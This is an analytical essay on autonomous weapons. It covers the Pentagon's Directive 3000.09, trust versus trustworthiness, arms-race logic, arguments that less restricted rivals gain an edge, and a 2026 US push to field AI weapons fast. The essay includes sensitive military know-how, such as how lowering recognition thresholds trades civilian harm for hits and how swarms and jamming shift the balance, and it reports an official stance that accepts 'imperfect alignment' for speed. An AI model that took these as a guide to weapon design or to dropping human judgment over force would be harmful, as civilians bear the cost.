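# Autonomous Weapons and the Fear of Adversary Advantage: Why Defence Planners Want Autonomy They Can Trust, and Whether Pursuing It Feeds an Arms Race

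## Autonomous weapons, trust and the logic of arms races

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Warships have carried guns of this kind since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles. Better sensors and advances in artificial intelligence now make it practical to put similar functions into drones, boats and ground vehicles, and defence planners disagree about how far to go. Many fear that a rival who hands more decisions to machines will gain a military advantage. Often the same planners also fear that the machines will fail or be deceived by an enemy, or that the rush to build them will make war more likely.

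Much of the vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the president ordered another revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The original was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

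### Who selects the target?

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the seeker onto one tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself to the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can also find and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person decides which ones to attack.

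An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some have a supervisor, who watches and can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. (The 2012 term was "human-supervised"; the 2023 term is "operator-supervised".) The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for the last-ditch defence of ships, works this way in its automatic mode. Other autonomous weapons have no supervisor. The crew of an Israeli Harpy, a small explosive drone, launches it towards an area without picking out a particular radar for it to attack. The drone circles there until it detects a radar transmitting, then dives on it.

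The distinction is harder to apply to missiles that find their target after launch. A crew may fire an anti-ship missile at a patch of sea beyond the horizon, and the seeker switches on only when the missile arrives. The Pentagon counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the ship they chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile and on what other ships are nearby. The glossary is stricter about groups of targets. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon even though a person entered the model.

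Mines are hard to classify for a different reason. Once laid, a naval mine senses a hull and explodes without an operator. On a literal reading that is at least close to autonomy, and navies have laid such mines for more than a century. The Pentagon excludes mines from the Directive, along with cyber capabilities. It has practical reasons, since other treaties and policies deal with mines, but the boundary therefore rests partly on convention as well as on logic.

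Ship defence guns raise the reverse problem. The Phalanx clearly meets the definition, but it is hardly what most people picture when they hear "killer robot". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, addressed this confusion in October 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They complain that people who use the same words may be imagining anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, instead of whether it is autonomous.

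Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader definition in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They would include the software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and directs a whole force, as well as the munition itself. Horowitz and Kahn say software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system, because humans then decide whether to act on its output. For now a person usually does make that decision, so the dispute is partly about labels. It would become substantive if people stopped making that decision, which Bondar and Mande expect to happen soon.

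Writers disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that they did not yet exist, although the Harpy had been on sale since the 1990s. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. They use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. That definition is much stricter than the Directive's, and the Harpy would probably not meet it. Writers who say such weapons are decades old and writers who say nobody has built one may therefore be using different definitions.

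### What the Pentagon requires

The central rule in both versions of the Directive is that designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every shot.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let three kinds of weapon go through ordinary approval: semi-autonomous weapons; weapons that apply non-lethal force to equipment, for example by jamming it; and human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything else before formal development and again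 before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive this review, except for the legal part, if there was an urgent military need.

The rules also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be built so that it would not start selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications. Testers had to check that weapons worked against "adaptive adversaries", meaning people trying to defeat them.

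Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's own news report on the revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the change was not radical and called the result an inadequate response to the dangers. The most visible edit, removing the word "human" before "operator" throughout the definitions, matters less than it may seem because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

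Other edits matter more. The Pentagon extended the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against attack. For systems that use AI, it added requirements that trained staff be able to audit and explain the technology, that someone monitor it after fielding for changes in its surroundings or data, and that engineers be able to reprogram it quickly when it does not behave as intended. It also replaced the paragraph about lost communications with a more general condition that an exempt semi-autonomous weapon must have no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

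The wording on reliability softened too. In 2012 testing was to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but in 2023 it was to provide "sufficient confidence" that they would. Under a new sentence in the definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. The new wording is more candid, since no test programme can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in battle, but somebody still has to judge how much confidence is sufficient.

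### Trust and trustworthiness

The debate about autonomous weapons quickly goes wrong if it treats "trust" and "trustworthiness" as the same thing, as ordinary speech does. A system is trustworthy if it does what it should, within known limits. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, so a commander can trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to use a trustworthy one.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, based its thinking on this distinction. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) set two requirements for designers. They must make a system that operates in a trustworthy way on the missions it was built for. They must also make it easy for people or other machines to tell whether a system in the field is still operating reliably and within its competence, so that they can act if it is not.

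The second requirement exists because a weapon's reliability depends on its circumstances. A warehouse robot works in a building arranged to suit its operation, and nobody is trying to trick it. A military drone may meet smoke, ice, jamming or a false GPS signal on the same afternoon, and the enemy may have caused some of these deliberately. A good record on the test range is therefore only partial evidence of how the drone will perform in the field.

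Suppose a drone's software identifies tanks correctly 95 times out of 100 in clear air and 60 times out of 100 through smoke. An operator who accepts every identification trusts the software too much in smoke, while one who saw it fail in smoke and now ignores it everywhere trusts it too little in clear air. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so the operator should trust the software less in smoke than in clear air. To do that, the operator needs some way of knowing when smoke is degrading the software's performance. Telling operators that the drone is right "about 80% of the time" would lead them to trust it too much in smoke and too little in clear air.

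The Board warned that people misapply systems when they trust them too much or too little. Raising trust is therefore not a good aim by itself, since a persuasive sales demonstration can do that. Planners need trusted autonomy, meaning autonomy that is reliable enough, and understood well enough, that commanders will use it and are right to. This depends partly on assurance, the engineering evidence that a system will behave as required, and partly on displays, warnings and training that let people notice when it has stopped doing so.

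### Security dilemmas, arms races and crises

The more a country's commanders can rely on a weapon, the more reason its neighbours have to fear it. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes others less safe and they respond in kind, even if nobody intends aggression. In the 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union began to build missile defences around Moscow. American planners saw a threat to their ability to retaliate, and partly for that reason pressed ahead with missiles that carried several warheads each. Soviet designers followed, and each country ended up facing far more warheads than before.

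In an arms race, each side sets the size or pace of its purchases by what the other is buying, or seems about to buy. In 1909 British ministers who had argued over whether to order four battleships or six ended up ordering eight, for fear that Germany was secretly speeding up its own programme. By 1912 Germany had far fewer of the new ships than they had predicted, which shows that a government may respond to strength it only imagines its rival has. A rising budget for drones does not establish that a race is on, because armed forces also replace worn-out equipment routinely. Establishing that requires evidence that one side changed its plans because of the other.

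Crisis stability concerns a much shorter period, the days or hours when war already looks possible. A crisis is stable to the degree that neither side gains by striking first. In June 1967 Egypt's aircraft stood in the open on their airfields, and Israel destroyed most of them in a single morning. Israel's own air force depended on a handful of bases, so its leaders had reason to fear waiting. Under such conditions even a government that prefers peace may attack, because it expects the other side to reason the same way.

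### How the worries came together

In July 2012, four months before the Pentagon issued its first Directive on its own autonomous weapons, a task force of Pentagon advisers finished the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). More than 50 countries had by then bought surveillance drones, but the task force found little evidence that anyone in the Department was planning how to counter an enemy's autonomous systems. The task force warned that, without such planning, these systems might become the next "knowable" capability surprise, one that planners had every opportunity to foresee.

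The same task force found that American forces were neglecting autonomous functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and return to base after a lost radio link. It thought this was partly because operators did not trust the machines to do as intended. The operators had some reason for distrust, since no uncrewed autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before it went to the field. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had wanted the equipment at once, and troops often learned to use it in combat.

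In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board connected the fear of surprise with the shortage of trust, which had been separate parts of the argument in 2012. The Board argued that the Pentagon had to speed up its use of autonomy, partly to stay ahead of adversaries who would use it too, and that trust was "core" to whether it could do so. This gave research on trust a competitive purpose as well as a protective one.

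Two allies named research programmes after the idea of trust in autonomy. Australia's defence department set up a research centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems in the late 2010s, with industry and universities as partners. In 2020 Britain's public research funder began a programme on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which included civilian uses such as driverless cars and health care. "Trusted" and "trustworthy" differ in meaning, because users can trust a system without having grounds to do so.

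Planners fear facing autonomous weapons in battle without having any of their own, but they also fear depending on the ones they have. Adopting them slowly eases the second fear but increases the first. The Board's members held that without trust the armed forces would adopt such systems only in extreme cases, such as missions they could not otherwise perform. On those missions, a commander also has the fewest alternatives if the machine goes wrong.

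## The argument that less restricted rivals will gain an edge

Planners who fear facing autonomous weapons without having their own usually argue that a state that holds back will fall behind. They reason that any government can get the technology because it is commercial, that some rivals will let machines use lethal force under looser rules than the United States and its allies accept, and that autonomy gives whoever uses it an advantage in battle.

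The best-known statements of this argument come from a small circle of American officials. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, ordered the study of autonomy that the Defense Science Board published in 2016. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, cited its findings in speeches before it appeared. Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress. The commission's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021) opposed a ban. Because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

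### Technology anyone can buy

*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) contrasted AI with the precision weapons of the 1970s. The Pentagon bet on advanced electronics then because it correctly judged that the Soviet Union could not do the same. Work said it could not make the same bet on AI because businesses were driving the advances, "which means they'll be available to everybody". A closer parallel was the period between the world wars, when every major power could get tanks, aircraft and radios, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best.

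The Defense Science Board illustrated the point with two machines. One was a quadcopter on sale for $400 on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. It flew itself using GPS and inertial navigation, carried a thermal sensor, and could fly for 18 minutes with a one-kilogram load. The other was the Haiyan, a Chinese underwater vehicle that could dive to 1,000 metres, travel 1,000 kilometres and stay out for 30 days. The Board saw clear combat potential in the Haiyan, which it thought could be equipped to track submarines, fight surface ships or sweep mines.

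Neither machine fit the Board's description of an autonomous weapon. The quadcopter's autonomy kept it in the air and on course, and the Haiyan carried sensors. The examples show that anyone could buy or build a vehicle that steered itself, which is easier than building one that reliably tells a tank from a tractor. Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that recognition software needs large amounts of training data, and that armed forces cannot always foresee the conditions in which they will use the software. A good collection of images of enemy tanks in fog, for example, is harder to buy than a quadcopter.

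Still, cheap parts are enough for some purposes. NSCAI expected makeshift autonomous weapons, built mostly from commercial components, to be particularly hard for governments to control.

If everyone can copy the technology, a rival's lead should be short too, which is a problem for the argument as a whole. Work drew the same conclusion about any American lead, saying that the Pentagon "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech in Brussels in April 2016, he accepted that other countries would be "fast followers" as long as the United States and NATO stayed in front.

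A short lead is frightening only if the war ends before the other side catches up or the important part is slow to copy. Both were true in 1940. France had plenty of good tanks, but Germany had worked out how to use tanks with radios and aircraft, and France fell in six weeks. Whether autonomy resembles this case depends on how much of its value lies in training and organisation, which armies learn slowly, rather than in software, which they can copy quickly.

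### Why rivals might accept looser rules

The Defense Science Board thought many potential adversaries would probably have less restrictive policies than the United States, especially on lethal autonomy. Planners who assumed an enemy would use autonomy as American forces did would therefore underestimate the threat. The Board offered this as a judgement and cited no rival's doctrine or rules in the passage.

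Kendall told an Army conference in August 2016 that American forces take great care not to kill civilians, that adversaries might not, and that a force that worries less about killing them decides faster (Breaking Defense, *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, 2016). Kendall had recently seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. Kendall said that automating the last step would take "nothing" and that others were going to do it.

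Army leaders at the same event objected. Patrick Murphy, the service's second-ranking civilian, said that competitors and terrorists did not share American values but that the Army would not compromise its own. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had never suggested changing the policy. These replies concern what the United States ought to do, not whether Kendall was right that doing it would bring a military disadvantage.

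In the December 2015 speech, Work suggested that authoritarian governments would delegate the most, because their rulers regard people as the weak link in a military machine and so will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His precedent was the Soviet "reconnaissance-strike complex", a planned network of sensors and long-range weapons that he said was going to be completely automated. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might be possible in the near future. The NZ Herald reported that Work added, at a public event the following March, that such weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders.

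This is plausible, but one Soviet plan and one general's forecast are weak evidence for it. In its report on the December speech, Breaking Defense pointed to a case that fits the argument poorly. Imperial Germany, hardly a democracy, invented the infiltration tactics of the First World War, which depended on small groups of soldiers using their own initiative. A ruler who fears disloyal officers may also be just as afraid of software that an enemy or a plotter at home could subvert, and so be less willing to rely on it.

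NSCAI had somewhat more evidence by 2021. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like Directive 3000.09, and their processes for testing and approving autonomous weapons were secret, "if they exist at all". Russia had sent uncrewed ground vehicles with limited autonomy to Syria, where they performed poorly. China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter that its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

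The Syrian episode is good evidence that Russia will field equipment before it is ready, but the robot didn't work, so it is a poor example of an advantage. The advertisement is weaker evidence, because arms makers exaggerate and it describes what a customer could do, not what the Chinese army allows. Secrecy is the weakest evidence, because a government can have strict rules without publishing them. There are also signs of restraint and distrust of machines in both the Russian and Chinese armed forces.

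American rules are also looser than American officials tended to suggest. Kendall said that policy required "meaningful human control" over lethal systems. Work said in Brussels that, under the American approach, humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period". The Directive requires neither, and senior officials can approve weapons that select their own targets. If Russia or China has an edge here, it comes more from greater willingness to approve such weapons than from looser rules.

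### Where the advantage would come from

The Defense Science Board listed six conditions in which more autonomy pays:

- decisions have to be fast;
- there is a great deal of data, of many kinds;
- communications are intermittent;
- the operation has many moving parts;
- the mission is dangerous;
- the mission is long.

The Board used "autonomy" broadly, to include planning software and supply systems, and most of these conditions give no reason to let a machine choose whom to attack. Danger, for instance, is a reason to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but the pilot can still fly it from a trailer. In the briefing slides *Ground Robotics*, Scharre, an analyst who had helped write the 2012 Directive, gives only two reasons for taking the human out of the decision itself: speed and loss of communications.

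Decision speed matters most in defence against missiles. In Brussels, Work gave the example of a ship or base with 60 missiles coming at it. Subsonic missiles cover roughly 300 metres a second, so if radar first detects them 30 kilometres away, the crew has about 100 seconds, or less than two seconds for each missile. No one can assess and assign targets that fast. But the Pentagon already exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review, so a less scrupulous rival gains little here.

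In attack, the benefit is being able to act "inside an adversary's operations cycle", as the Defense Science Board put it, which means finishing one round of observing, deciding and acting before the enemy finishes theirs. Suppose a howitzer fires and drives away within four minutes. A force that needs five minutes to find it, approve a strike and land a shell will miss. A rival that skips the approval might save enough time to hit it, but might not if most of the delay is in finding the gun or in the shell's flight. Work made a similar point in an interview with Joint Force Quarterly (2017), saying that the purpose was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, not just to make faster decisions.

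The Board warned that swarms of low-cost vehicles could overwhelm sensors and use up the defender's interceptors and other weapons. If 100 drones attack a battery with 40 interceptors that never miss, 60 get through. Even the successful shots can cost the defender far more than the attacker. If the drones cost $400 each and an interceptor costs $100,000 (an invented figure), the defender spends $4 million to destroy $16,000 worth of drones. The Board wanted to exploit the same imbalance, and valued some of the projects it recommended because they might cost an adversary more to counter than they cost the United States to deploy.

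The advantage in that example comes mostly from low cost, and a piloted drone can be just as cheap. Autonomy becomes important when there are too few pilots or radio channels, since a hundred piloted drones in the air at once need a hundred pilots and a hundred video links. Robert Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm, replacing several operators per vehicle. Defenders can also save money by using guns or jammers instead of missiles. Kallenborn expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones because they need not move and can be designed for ground the defender knows.

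**Operating without a radio link** is the potential advantage that depends most directly on what the enemy does. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone needs to receive video and send commands, and a jammer can block either one. Jamming GPS is a separate problem. Reports describe Russian forces doing this in eastern Ukraine by 2015, causing Ukrainian drones to crash. A drone can navigate without GPS by using a camera or inertial sensors, and this doesn't require it to choose targets. But a drone that has lost contact with its pilot must stop, follow its last instructions or decide for itself.

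**Endurance** is a reason to delegate decisions to a machine mainly where operators cannot stay in contact with it. A crew on land can fly an aircraft in shifts for as long as it has fuel, but radio barely travels under water. The Haiyan's top speed was about 7 kilometres an hour, and at that speed it would use up its range in six days. To patrol for a month, it would have to average little more than 1 kilometre an hour. A vehicle that surfaces only rarely during a month at sea meets things its operators did not foresee. The Board imagined networks of smart mines and underwater vehicles that could blockade a stretch of sea while telling warships from fishing boats, which they would have to do without an operator's help.

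**Looser rules of engagement** increase the benefit of all of these. Recognition software typically scores how closely an object resembles a target, and people set the score at which the weapon attacks. With a lower threshold, the weapon hits more real targets but also more civilian vehicles, such as buses. A force that accepts this harm to civilians can therefore use the same software in more places and earlier in its development. The advantage is limited because even a ruthless commander doesn't want drones to attack friendly tanks or be wasted on wrecks.

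Kendall and Work disagreed about how much a force loses by keeping people involved. Work thought that humans and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone, and cited a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs using three computers won against grandmasters and machines. Kendall told the Army conference that this might be true but wondered for how long. His doubt proved right in chess, where programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. Work's favourite example therefore no longer supports the claim that the human contribution will last, although war differs from chess in that its rules are not fixed and the enemy hides most of its forces.

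### An illustration: a hundred drones under jamming

Whether self-guiding drones outperform remotely piloted ones can depend on how heavily the enemy jams. In a hypothetical example, piloted drones hit their targets 60% of the time if they keep their links, while self-guiding drones need no link but hit only 40% of the time. If heavy jamming leaves only 30% of the piloted drones with links, 100 of them make 18 hits, compared with 40 for 100 self-guiding drones. If the jamming is weak and 90% keep their links, the piloted drones make 54 hits.

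The two methods perform equally well when two-thirds of the links survive, because 60% of 67 is about 40. In a third possible design, a pilot flies the drone until the link fails, and the drone then guides itself.

| Share of drones that keep their link | Hits, piloted | Hits, self-guiding | Hits, piloted until the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 40 | 46 |
| 67% | 40 | 40 | 53 |
| 90% | 54 | 40 | 58 |

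The mixed design does best in every row, so a commander who cares only about hits would use both pilots and autonomy. The remaining choice is whether to let the drone carry on alone after it loses its link. If the pilot had already picked out a tank before the jamming started, and the drone only follows that tank, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The harder question of whether to let the drone select a target itself arises only if it loses contact before anyone has chosen one.

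The example leaves out wrong targets. Of the 60 self-guiding drones that miss, perhaps 50 crash in fields and 10 hit ambulances or friendly trucks. A force that counts those 10 strikes may prefer 18 hits to 40, though one that ignores them would not. The example also treats the hit rates as fixed, although an enemy facing self-guiding drones has reason to spend less on jammers and more on decoys. A pilot can still control a drone through a fibre-optic cable however strong the radio jamming is, though the cable limits where the drone can go.

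### From falling behind to opposing a ban

Scharre argues in his slides that there are good reasons not to build autonomous weapons, but that enemies may not share them. He then asks whether a military whose job is to win wars can risk falling behind if the weapons give a decisive advantage. He also quotes Work, who asked in May 2016 how the United States would respond if rivals' machines proved able to decide faster, "even if they're bad". It is easy to overlook that both questions are conditional.

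NSCAI used this worry to argue against a treaty. It noted that states had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and it feared that any definition broad enough to be clear would also restrict weapons American forces already had. It also judged that nobody could verify compliance. An autonomous drone and a piloted one can look identical, so inspectors would need to examine the code inside at short notice, and no government would give an enemy that access. NSCAI said promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones". A ban would then bind mainly the countries that obey international law, and might split the United States from allies who signed.

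The point about inspection is strong for any weapon that differs from a permitted one only in its software. The prediction about Russia and China, however, assumes what the argument needs to establish about their intentions. The commission was also less strict about verification elsewhere in the same chapter, where it urged the United States to seek pledges from both countries that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and admitted that nobody could verify them. It reasoned that such pledges could still help because a state that is confident others are not building risky systems has less reason to build its own. If that holds for nuclear command, the impossibility of inspection cannot by itself rule out limits on other weapons. The commission would need to add that states would gain more by cheating on drones, which may well be true. It did leave room for limits on particular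 types of weapon if verification became possible.

In its section on adversaries, the Defense Science Board recommended better intelligence on foreign autonomous systems and work on ways to defeat them, a narrower lesson than people often attribute to it. It wanted to avoid a repeat of cyber warfare, where the Pentagon had concentrated on attack, neglected to harden its own systems, and was by then spending large sums to patch them. The Board wanted faster adoption of autonomy in general, but Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, noted that it made no specific recommendation on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use. One can accept that rivals will field such weapons and still conclude that the best response is a good defence against them.

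### The version for a small army

Countries with few soldiers have a reason to want autonomous systems that hardly depends on their rivals' ethics. *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, makes this case for Australia. An offset strategy tries to make up for an opponent's strength by changing how one fights, instead of matching it tank for tank. When Work used the term, he meant the American effort to stay ahead of China and Russia. The Australian paper has a more modest aim, in which a "middle power" with a small defence force would use autonomous systems to make up for its lack of mass and keep an edge in its own region.

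Australia has long relied on knowing more than its neighbours and turning that knowledge into better equipment. If one soldier can direct ten vehicles, a small army can cover more ground and put fewer people at risk. But drones spread quickly, and neighbouring states are getting better at adopting them. The paper concludes that Australia has limited time to act, and it calls for more investment in domestic arms firms and a military culture that tolerates creative risk-taking.

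This version of the argument holds even if every rival follows rules as strict as Australia's, because it rests on a shortage of people. It is more vulnerable to copying, since a neighbour with a larger population can buy the same vehicles and have the soldiers as well. The paper treats the regional spread of lethal autonomous weapons as important but outside its scope, so it does not settle how neighbours would respond to the strategy it recommends.

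### Which premises could be false

All four steps rest at least partly on checkable facts. The claim that the technology is available everywhere is strongest for airframes, cameras and navigation. It would be wrong about dependable target recognition, the part that matters most, if that turned out to need combat data that only a few armed forces have.

The claim about looser rules is about how rivals behave, so published policies and speeches can't settle it. It would be false if Russian and Chinese commanders kept people in charge of targeting because they wanted control or did not trust the software, regardless of their ethical views. Evidence would have to come from the weapons they field, the settings they use and who gives the order to fire.

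Whether autonomy gives an advantage depends on the circumstances. Kallenborn argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on which applications matter, how reliable they are when an enemy interferes with them, and what they cost. The useful test compares piloted and self-guiding weapons against the same opponent under the same jamming, and counts the wrong targets hit as well as the right ones.

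The last step of the argument is the most likely to fail, even if the others hold. "Holding back" could mean having no drones, only piloted ones, or drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose. The first would probably be disastrous against a well-equipped enemy. The third might be a very small disadvantage, if most control links fail only after the pilot has picked a target.

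## The argument for fielding fast and accepting incomplete trust

If a rival gains an edge by fielding autonomy sooner, every month a country spends making its own weapons trustworthy weakens its military position. In 2026 the US government based its policy on that concern. It holds that troops should get the technology now, find its faults by using it and fix them along the way, because delay is the larger risk.

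### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this argument on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", so the department had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned drone, in that sense, would sometimes do things they did not intend.

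Most of the strategy is about administration. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to show a first result. In one of them, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology firms compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release.

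Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow hiring and contracting. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech on 12 January he treated barriers in testing as operational risks. On this view, a drone waiting to be tested can lead to deaths just as a faulty one can, because troops have to fight without it.

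The strategy mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so its text does not support Human Rights Watch's (2026) statement that it had apparently removed that requirement. The worry still has some basis, because the Directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, so on a plain reading the new board could waive parts of it. Congress had at least provided for notification of waivers under the Directive, in a section of the 2026 defence act listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

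### Why delay might be the larger risk

The best argument for fielding early is that forces learn faster from using weapons in the field than from testing them on a range. Testers can reproduce the jamming and decoys they know about, but an enemy keeps changing them. Hegseth drew this lesson from Ukraine in a speech on 30 September, saying that no single type of drone wins wars and that a force needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

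A made-up example shows how much the speed of updates could matter. One army fields a drone that fails on half its missions and updates the software every two weeks. A second army tests for longer, fields a drone that fails on a fifth of its missions, and updates it every three months. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining failures, the first army's drone becomes the more reliable one after 20 weeks. After a year it fails on about 3% of its missions, compared with 13% for the second army's.

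The example holds only if engineers can find out why a drone failed and their fixes last. Finding the cause is hard when the wreck and its recordings lie behind enemy lines. An enemy who switches to a new jamming frequency undoes some of the fixes, which makes quick updates more valuable but last month's success rate a poorer guide to next month's. The hasty army also learns mostly about common faults. A fault that appears once in ten thousand flights may not show up until it does serious harm, and finding it beforehand takes extensive testing.

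A second argument is that it would be wasteful to demand the same proof of reliability from a cheap drone as from a crewed fighter, because the drone can fail without disaster. A software failure in the fighter may kill the pilot and destroy an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars. If a drone costing a few hundred dollars loses its way and crashes in a field, the unit sends another.

This is convincing for drones that fail by doing nothing, but much less so for drones that fail by attacking the wrong thing, because the damage then has no relation to the drone's price. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised this in a June letter to Hegseth. An accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to withdraw the use of its bases or airspace, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to cause one by manipulating systems that the Pentagon fielded in haste. An error at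 the start of the 2026 war with Iran shows how much harm a wrong target can cause, though nobody has blamed an autonomous weapon for it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

The third argument is that a lead may compound. The force that fields first collects more data and trains more operators. This improves its systems, which gives it reason to use them more. A rival that starts a year later could then fall further behind every month. Hegseth wrote that America's advantages include two decades of operational data that "no other military can replicate".

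Much of that data comes from campaigns against insurgents who had few jammers and no air force, so its value against China is uncertain. A lead also compounds only if it rests on something rivals can't copy. Software and airframes spread quickly, as Robert Work and the Defense Science Board pointed out, so a growing lead would have to come from private combat data or trained people and good organisation. The strategy also describes the United States as already ahead. If leads compound, a few months of extra testing would do less harm to the country in front than to the country behind. Supporters of speed would reply, correctly, that a leader who slows down stops compounding, but then the argument should be about how long the delay would be.

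Hegseth applied one comparison of risks to everything the department does with AI. The risks of delay may well be larger for software that drafts memos, but that is little evidence that they are larger for a weapon that selects its own targets. The department has to make the comparison again for each type of weapon and each place where commanders might use it.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

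On 5 June the president ordered the whole national security establishment to favour speed. The White House memorandum told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. The memorandum also makes the familiar claim, without offering evidence, that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

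The memorandum is more careful than the January strategy about whether the technology works. It requires agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable, defined as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The systems must also be robust, meaning that they keep working in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions their designers intended. The memorandum prioritises research on reliability and robustness, calls for a test range for national security uses of AI, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It includes no instruction for cases where a weapon is ready to field but there is not yet enough evidence that it is reliable.

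The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week that the period was ending. By early December the Pentagon had not published a revised directive, and the Department of Defense version of January 2023 was still the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. The memorandum also promised a classified annex. So nobody outside the government can yet say whether the new policy loosens the old one.

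People who discussed the revision with NOTUS in June had different concerns. Gallego feared that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on this technology might be out of date in six months and had to account for what adversaries were doing. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less concerned about changes to the Directive because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work.

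A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong about both the original Directive and its 2023 revision. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

### A very large request and a new command

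The administration requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for fielding drones in large numbers, for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Puresource News, so the request was about 240 times as large.

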